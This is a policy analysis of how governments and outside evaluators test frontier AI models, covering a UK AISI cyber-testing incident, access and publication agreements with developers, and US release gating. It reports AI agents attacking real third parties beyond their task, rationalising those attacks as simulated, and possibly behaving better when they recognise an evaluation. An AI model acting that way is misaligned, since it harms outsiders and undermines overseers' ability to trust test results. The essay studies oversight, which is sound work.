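AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, having first told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of this happened. It promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Meanwhile, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume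 most testing.

Outside review has moved more slowly. In August UK AISI said it intended METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent review, and that they were still settling its scope. In late October XenoSpectrum still described the review as forthcoming. METR has the right expertise because it runs its own agent evaluations. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of these evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That experience could also make METR lenient about habits common among testers, and UK AISI calls its own choice of settings "common practice".

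Representatives of the institute appeared at a hearing before MPs on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The following month, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee said British rules lacked, among other things, mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to demand access to models.

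### What the incident shows about ordinary use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between 11% and 35%. But some agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent and the uncertainty is greater.

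The 21% figure is not the chance that a customer's AI agent will attack a stranger, because the customer's version has its filters on and the customer has probably not asked it to break into anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". UK AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

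Later research weakens what is otherwise a good argument against public alarm. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it took everyone it met for part of a simulation, the incident would reveal little about how it treats people it knows to be real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at UK AISI rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and put models through it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

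"Ordinary use" also covers a wide range of conditions. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe is very far from the July test, but a company that gives an agent a hard task, broad access and a weekend without supervision is much closer. In its October account of the investigation, UK AISI (2026) argued that the findings matter outside testing because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. The incident therefore provides little evidence about most of what the public does with AI today, and rather more about the uses that companies are now selling.

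Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved much better in the follow-up tests, and the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training as a possible cause, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Whether the result should reassure the public depends almost entirely on which explanation is right. The answer matters less to a threat analyst, because a model that behaves well in a test may be just as able to hack as before. To verify Anthropic's explanation, someone would need a test that the model could not tell from real work, but the events of July showed the risk of including the real world in a test.

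Nobody can repeat the original July test, because GitHub and UK AISI have removed what the agents left behind, the people the agents targeted now know about the test, and the institute no longer gives agents open internet access by default. A sceptic can still read the records or run a simulation.

The result would have been even less useful to a gatekeeper. The evaluation measured whether agents could solve a hacking challenge, so the score would not have reflected the attacks on outsiders. An official who blocked Mythos 5 because of those attacks would have been applying a rule that nobody had written when Anthropic submitted the model.

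### When the institute reports its own failure

How much an institute's results reassure the public depends on how likely it is to report bad news, which outsiders can seldom observe. They could in August 2026, when UK AISI had to report an incident of its own. It published an account within a week and admitted specific mistakes. In September Narayan, the minister for AI, listed the incident alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic in his statement to Parliament.

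Disclosing the incident should count in the institute's favour, though perhaps less than it first appears to, because other people already knew. An outsider had publicly warned that the agent's code was malicious, and the institute had to contact GitHub and the people affected. Even a secretive institute might have disclosed the incident, expecting the story to come out anyway.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much it matters whether others already knew. Suppose a citizen thinks the institute is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid institute would disclose such an incident 95% of the time. If a secretive institute would disclose it 60% of the time because others knew, the disclosure raises the citizen's belief in the institute's candour from 50% to 61%. If nobody else had known and a secretive institute would have disclosed it only 10% of the time, that belief would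 have risen to 90%. The incident also embarrassed only the institute and two American companies, so its disclosure is weak evidence about whether UK AISI would publish a finding that embarrassed a minister or a British company.

The institute was also describing its own conduct, and its account was fairly favourable. It called the agents' actions "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but the evaluation was measuring hacking skill, and a general security alarm uncovered the behaviour three days after it began. The institute declined Scientific American's interview requests.

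Outside experts gave mixed views in the same article. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought the institute was right to disclose the incident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn also thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, so the two disagree less than it first appears. The lack of monitoring seems the fairest criticism, because threat assessment was a reason to use permissive settings but not to run the test without live monitoring.

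METR's review would be useful even if UK AISI has been entirely honest, because an organisation searching its own records can easily miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into other people's systems. It found a fourth only while assembling records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. UK AISI is also auditing its past evaluations, and preparing them for an outsider might well turn up something that its own audit would miss.

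The July incident would have been even more awkward for an institute that also decided on releases. Such an institute might have to refuse a release because the developer had contained its models badly, and the developer's lawyers could then point to the institute's own containment failure.

### Running several conditions in one programme

An institute could address most of these conflicts by running the test several ways and reporting each result separately. One team could test a model with and without its safeguards, and keep a fixed configuration for the gatekeeper. UK AISI already does some of this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers what models can do separately from how well their safeguards hold, so a reader can learn that a model has a dangerous skill without concluding that any member of the public can use it.

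This is a strong reply, and it shows that the need for different settings does not alone justify different laboratories. But testing more settings takes many more runs. Suppose the institute had run the July test with safeguards on or off, open or simulated internet, and light or heavy elicitation. That makes eight combinations. With seven models, two ranges and ten repeats of each, the usual number in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute would have needed 1,120 runs. It made 122. Nobody needs all eight combinations, but even three well-chosen ones would take 420 runs, more than three times the July figure.

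Computers can do many runs in parallel, so staff time is probably the tighter constraint. UK AISI has said that building its test suites took thousands of staff hours. Someone then has to work out what the agents did from the records of each run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes records that run to hundreds of pages and one evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it all. Testers instead use other AI models to sort and label the material, which saves a great deal of time. But Pilditch and colleagues warn that this also gives evaluators more freedom in how they interpret the results, which makes the analysis harder to reproduce. A distrustful party would have to repeat that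 analysis as well.

Testing the public version is also taking more work. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as the other's. Stronger safeguards are good for the public, but testers have to work much longer before they can say anything useful about how the safeguards fail.

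Shared procedures could save some of this work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. An outsider could use this guidance to judge how an institute had run a test. China isn't a member of the network, so the guidance helps less with the hardest kind of verification.

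Even if the institute tests under separate conditions for each job, all the tests share one queue. If a model arrives three weeks before its release, the institute has to decide which tests to run first. If it starts with the maximum-capability runs, it may have only a few days left to test the version the public will use. If it starts with the public version, ministers may not learn about a new hacking ability until after the launch.

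Each extra condition also requires the developer's cooperation. UK AISI could switch off the cyber classifiers in July only because the companies treat it as "a trusted testing partner", and they could stop doing so.

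## Access by consent: depending on developers while judging them

If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating with UK AISI, the institute could still test their models after release, as any paying customer can. But it could start testing a model's new hacking abilities only on the day hackers could start using them, and it would have to test with the safeguards on. Nearly every advantage a government tester has over a customer comes from the developer, which can refuse to provide it.

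### What developers supply

Developers supply early versions of their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such late tests could not have caught the "Hugging Face incident", because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own hacking tests.

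Developers also "frequently" give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. UK AISI writes in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. A tester who knows how a filter works can attack its weak points directly instead of guessing.

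A developer that wants to withhold something seldom needs to refuse outright. It can send the model late, leave out the software that makes the model good at long tasks, or take a week to answer an email. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators learn about a model and demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times. Tests run under these conditions will probably underestimate the model, and the people who read the score may never find out why it was low.

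Developers have some good reasons for withholding access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk that come with outside access, including theft of the model and stolen login credentials. Google supported the work, which covers only private evaluators, but government laboratories also have computers and passwords that attackers could target. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that it used to run public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. As a precaution, METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer's unreleased model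 they are testing and when, and they use a codename for it.

METR's record also gives a rough idea of how much independence depends on what a developer can withhold. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. METR marks twelve "Partnership", all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It marks the other three "No company involvement", and these cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with published parameters.

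### The American and British agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept these partnerships but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

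The renegotiation changed the purpose of the agreements. According to NIST, they now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, and they help the government understand both what the models can do and "the state of international AI competition". Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the tests will take place in those environments, though NIST's announcement does not quite say so.

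NIST did not announce how long a test lasts, whether the developer may read a report before publication, or what officials must keep confidential. Apart from a 30-day review window for some American models, outsiders know very little about how much time government testers get. Such secrecy is normal for the field. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant deep access through bespoke contracts "with terms rarely visible to the public", and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A reader of a short, favourable report therefore can't tell whether the testers found little, had little time, or agreed to leave something out.

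The leading companies promised Britain priority access in 2023, but in 2024 critics including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that three of the four major developers had not provided the pre-release access that UK AISI had requested. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI now receives recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

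Narayan's account is encouraging but incomplete. It names three companies, but not Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Early access to a "core" model also does not necessarily include the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent, and agents did the damage in July. The companies joined the present arrangement voluntarily and could end it, since the government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding.

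### The bargain in numbers

A developer that lets a government laboratory look for faults in its product gets free expert testing, some benefit from secret knowledge it could not buy, and the goodwill of officials. Suppose all this is worth 10 to the company, in arbitrary units, and delay and the risk of a leak reduce that by 2. If the institute publishes an adverse finding, the company loses 40, and it puts the chance of that at 0.3.

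The developer will agree if

V + F ≥ c + kpL,

where V is the value of access (10), F is any penalty for refusing, c is the cost of delay and leaks (2), p is the chance of an adverse finding (0.3) and L is the loss if the institute publishes it (40). The remaining term, k, is the share of the expected loss that is left after the company has reviewed the report. With no review, k is 1.

Under full publication with no penalty for refusing, the developer expects to lose 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14 by cooperating. This is more than the 10 it would gain, so it refuses. If it can review the report, and this halves its expected loss from publication, the total loss falls to 2 + 6 = 8 and it agrees. A penalty of 15 for refusing would also make it accept full publication, because it would have a net loss of 14 − 10 = 4 by accepting and 15 by refusing.

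In this example the institute conceded more than it had to. The developer would have agreed once review removed a third of the expected loss, and the penalty only had to exceed 4. Neither side knows the other's numbers, and an institute that badly wants the model is likely to offer too much.

With no review and no penalty, only developers that put the chance, p, of an adverse finding at 20% or less will volunteer, so the public would get complete reports on the models that least need them. A fixed penalty raises that threshold but doesn't remove it. A developer facing a penalty of 15 will accept full publication only if 2 + 40p is no more than 25, so p can be at most about 0.58. A company that puts p at 0.7 would rather pay the penalty. Any penalty therefore has to rise with the stakes, or the institute has to announce the refusal so that customers can draw their own conclusions.

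The way a company's review changes the report also matters, because a company can halve its expected loss in very different ways. Suppose that 30 models in 100 have a serious fault, that the tests catch all 30, and that the companies' reviews remove half of these findings. Of the 85 models without a published fault, 15 have one, or about 18%. With full publication the figure would be zero. But if the company only gets a few weeks to repair the fault before the institute reports both the fault and the repair, the company may save just as much and the public loses very little.

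Review can also remove trade secrets, which lowers the cost of leaks (c) and should not change the cost of adverse findings. This is the usual defence of review, and it works when the secret can be separated from the finding. Often it can't be. For example, evidence that a company's AI is speeding up the company's own research is both a warning to the public and useful information for a competitor.

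### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have tried several versions of this bargain and have published far more about their terms than governments have. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should call the tests an audit.

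By early 2026 METR had much better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and readers would not have known. Companies could also redact details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

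In September, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave, so the comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is.

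The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

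That right is valuable because, in the example with 85 apparently clean models, readers couldn't tell a clean report from a censored one. If the evaluator may say that the company removed something important, readers can at least treat the report with suspicion, though they still can't check the reasoning. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, conceded this on 4 December when she declined to give a House of Commons committee the full report. She wrote that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, accepting the case against publishing commercial secrets but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December, since keeping something from the public does not require keeping it from Parliament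 (Byrne, 2026).

The evaluators did make some unwelcome facts public. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less sure and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR also openly disagreed with Anthropic on a point that matters to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

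OpenAI's version followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently within a scope agreed beforehand, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that covers OpenAI's own alignment tests.

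NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, which is also why it could offer less than it had pledged.

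| Arrangement | What the testers saw | Could the company stop publication? | Could it remove details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Models, in informal pilots | Yes, METR had no right to disclose | Yes |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and their raw reasoning | No, but each could withdraw silently at an earlier stage | Yes, and METR noted only what it judged highly relevant |
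| METR inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | No | Yes, anything non-public, but METR could disclose it |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | No, but it can ask for a delay | Yes, confidential information |
| CAISI's agreements, May 2026 | Early models, often with reduced safeguards | Not announced | Not announced |

Access has generally increased and publication rights have improved since 2023, though not steadily. As late as October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were working under older terms that let Anthropic veto their entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use the veto or make any redactions, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, however, readers would not have heard about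 it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She thinks evaluators should worry less about verdicts and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November report fell well short of that standard because of its redactions.

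UK AISI chose METR to review its July incident, and METR lists UK AISI as both a partner and a funder. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. The review may be excellent, but in any other field people would question a reviewer's financial ties to the body under review.

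### Does consent destroy independence?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that a body which needs a company's permission cannot judge that company independently. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

An institute can't do its work on closed models before release without things that only developers have. It can do its work on open-weight models without them, and some of its work on closed models once they are on sale.

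Critics are right that a developer in Britain can refuse access, or withdraw it later, with almost no legal consequences, but the political consequences have grown. Five large American developers now have agreements with the US centre, so a company that refused would stand out, and a minister who declines to rule out legislation gives developers a reason to behave well. In the bargaining example, an informal penalty only a little above 4 would secure full publication, but nobody knows how large the real penalty is.

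The little evidence available is against the next claim, that publishing bad news makes developers less willing to cooperate. Four months after UK AISI published its account of the July incident, White still wrote that Anthropic looked forward to continuing its work with the institute. This is weak evidence because the institute had taken much of the blame itself, and a company might respond very differently to a report that blamed only the company.

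Finally, the critics conclude that an institute which fears losing access will soften its judgments. METR's account of its own pilot supports them. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or a minister might well want them. METR stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for its candour, and government institutes have published nothing comparable about their own compromises.

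Evaluators can also soften their findings for reasons other than fear. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff. People who share friends and a view of which risks matter may judge each other leniently without noticing. A law compelling access would not solve this problem.

The argument for accepting this dependence is that trust has given evaluators access no outsider had before. Companies have shown METR their strongest internal models and have given governments versions without safeguards. An evaluator with fewer obligations might have ended up with only a customer's account and the freedom to publish what it found there. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on the job. It seems decisive for threat assessment, because the institute can give ministers its full findings in private. It is much weaker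 for reassurance, because the public has to trust a report without knowing what the testers agreed to leave out. Someone trying to verify a developer's claim could accept a dependent tester if the terms were public, which is why Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is so useful.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Britain has already had a testing centre that depended on the company it judged. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to look for weaknesses in equipment that the Chinese company supplied to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board, and Ciaran Martin, the official who later criticised UK AISI's lack of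 monitoring, chaired it for several years. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year.

This centre's oversight board published damaging reports in 2018 and 2019, even though Huawei controlled the centre's money as well as its access. If the critics were right, that dependence should have made the centre lenient. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. It blamed poor software engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Huawei continued to fund the centre and show it source code.

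The bargaining example suggests why. Huawei's place in British networks depended on the centre, so Huawei faced a very large penalty for refusing. Officials on the board could also publish harsh reports because they were not the ones who needed daily help from Huawei's engineers.

AI developers are in a much stronger position than Huawei was. They need no comparable permission to sell a model in Britain, and ministers want their investment. Huawei was also a foreign company that many British politicians already distrusted, so it was politically easy to criticise. It would be harder for an institute to criticise Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

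For years the centre's engineers struggled to confirm that the source code they had examined was the same code that ran in the networks. An AI institute likewise has to take the developer's word that the model it tested is the model on sale. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

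The centre's findings did not decide the matter. In 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove existing 5G equipment made by the company by 2027, after American sanctions had cut into its supply of chips.

### A legal right to test

MPs on Byrne's committee have already complained that Britain has no legal power to demand access to models, and Narayan has not ruled one out. A statute would add the penalty that Britain's voluntary arrangement lacks, but it would also have to define what companies must submit. eWEEK points out that a duty to submit "the model" could cover the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Since July it has been clear that the agent is what matters for hacking, but a company may sell hundreds of different combinations of model, tools and access.

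Some American states have begun to legislate. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's new law lets a state agency recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one.

A British law would have less power over developers than an American federal law because the companies, apart from Google DeepMind, do most of their work abroad. If a developer refused, the most Britain could realistically do is fine it or keep it out of the British market, so the penalty can't be larger than that market is worth to the company. The market is probably worth a lot to the largest developers, but a company that expected its model to fail might launch in Britain later.

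An official with legal powers can demand a copy of a model, but can hardly force an engineer to mention that it does better with a certain tool. If a statute made cooperative companies reluctant, UK AISI could get more models but test them less well. A sensible law would probably set a modest minimum (the model, a fixed number of weeks to test it, and a version with reduced safeguards) and keep voluntary agreements for anything beyond that. This assumes that companies would keep volunteering more than the minimum, and some would not.

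To handle the disputes that would follow, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write down before testing what information it needs and why. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. The researchers also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, so that a company cannot improve its report by withholding information.

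Without waiting for Parliament, UK AISI could publish whether the developer of each major model granted access before release, how many days the testers had, whether they received a version with reduced safeguards, and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. None of this would reveal trade secrets or help criminals. A developer that refused access would have a row of blanks in the published record, which could hurt its sales, especially if competitors pointed it out to customers.

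## Should the tester also decide on release?

A law could give UK AISI access to every model it asked to test and still leave developers free to ignore the results. A government that wants bad results to have consequences can choose among four degrees of gating, which differ mainly in what happens to a developer that releases a model despite those results.

In the mildest arrangement, the institute only advises. It tells the developer and ministers what it found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. UK AISI works like this. A voluntary waiting period is slightly stricter, because the developer holds the model back for days or weeks while officials test it. The developer may still release the model whatever the officials find, so the government mainly gains time to prepare.

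A government can also make good results a condition of purchase. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that tells national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer that falls short loses those customers but can still sell to everyone else. Such conditions sometimes spread to other buyers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) gives the example of California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which could quickly change what other buyers expect. But criminals don't follow government procurement rules, so a purchasing rule would do little about the model that reached the hospital's drug pumps.

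Only a legal veto can stop a developer determined to launch. Officials can use one before release, as a licensing authority would, or afterwards, by ordering a model off the market.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary waiting period for models that are unusually good at hacking (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026, section 3). Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through CISA, its cyber defence agency. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three departments only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already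 had testing agreements with the main developers.

The departments had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the order covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into computers would stay below the threshold.

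The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST isn't on this second list, so it has a say in designing the process but no stated role in the determination. The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. Read literally, the sentence is about the threshold, and under a later clause developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets it. Ropes & Gray's interpretation, which is the usual one, is that the director also makes the final decision on each model.

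A developer with a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets during this time. The two sides choose the trusted partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

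Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order does not specify how long those partners keep it to themselves. A developer could release the model to the public a day later, or the two sides could restrict it to a small group indefinitely. Thirty days is also a maximum. Officials had originally planned on 90, and a developer that offered five would still comply with the order's wording. News reports often describe the period as a month of testing before a model reaches the public, as the Associated Press did in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

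The order doesn't say what happens if the testers find something alarming. This is a large gap for a waiting period, though perhaps an unavoidable one. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a licence without a statute authorising it, and the order doesn't invoke one. If so, the White House never had the power that section 3(c) gave up.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a separate export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, and the more powerful Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations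 had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, over thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a narrow technique for getting round the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release. The directive gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm.

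The controls lasted 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is strange because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power of preclearance.

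OpenAI's case came closer to a waiting period. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

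The model did not need such treatment under OpenAI's own rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, stayed below the company's "critical" level for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a "green light" from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

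In practice, officials delayed a model for about two weeks under arrangements that everyone described as voluntary. It is less clear why OpenAI complied. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the scheme a de facto licence, and complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get one.

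The waiting period seems to have worked as a gate largely because the government had just used a compulsory power. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but changed its plans two weeks after its competitor Anthropic lost its best product, and its chief executive announced the limited launch as "bad news". Anthropic's loss probably influenced that decision. There is some evidence against this explanation, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Still, GPT-5.6 should not be cited as proof that developers will wait when they have nothing to fear.

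Both cases also predate the framework the order called for, which Stanciuc reports the White House completed in early August. The administration has not published it, and outsiders do not know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). At least one large developer, Meta, was slow to join the earlier reviews. In June the White House was still urging it to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

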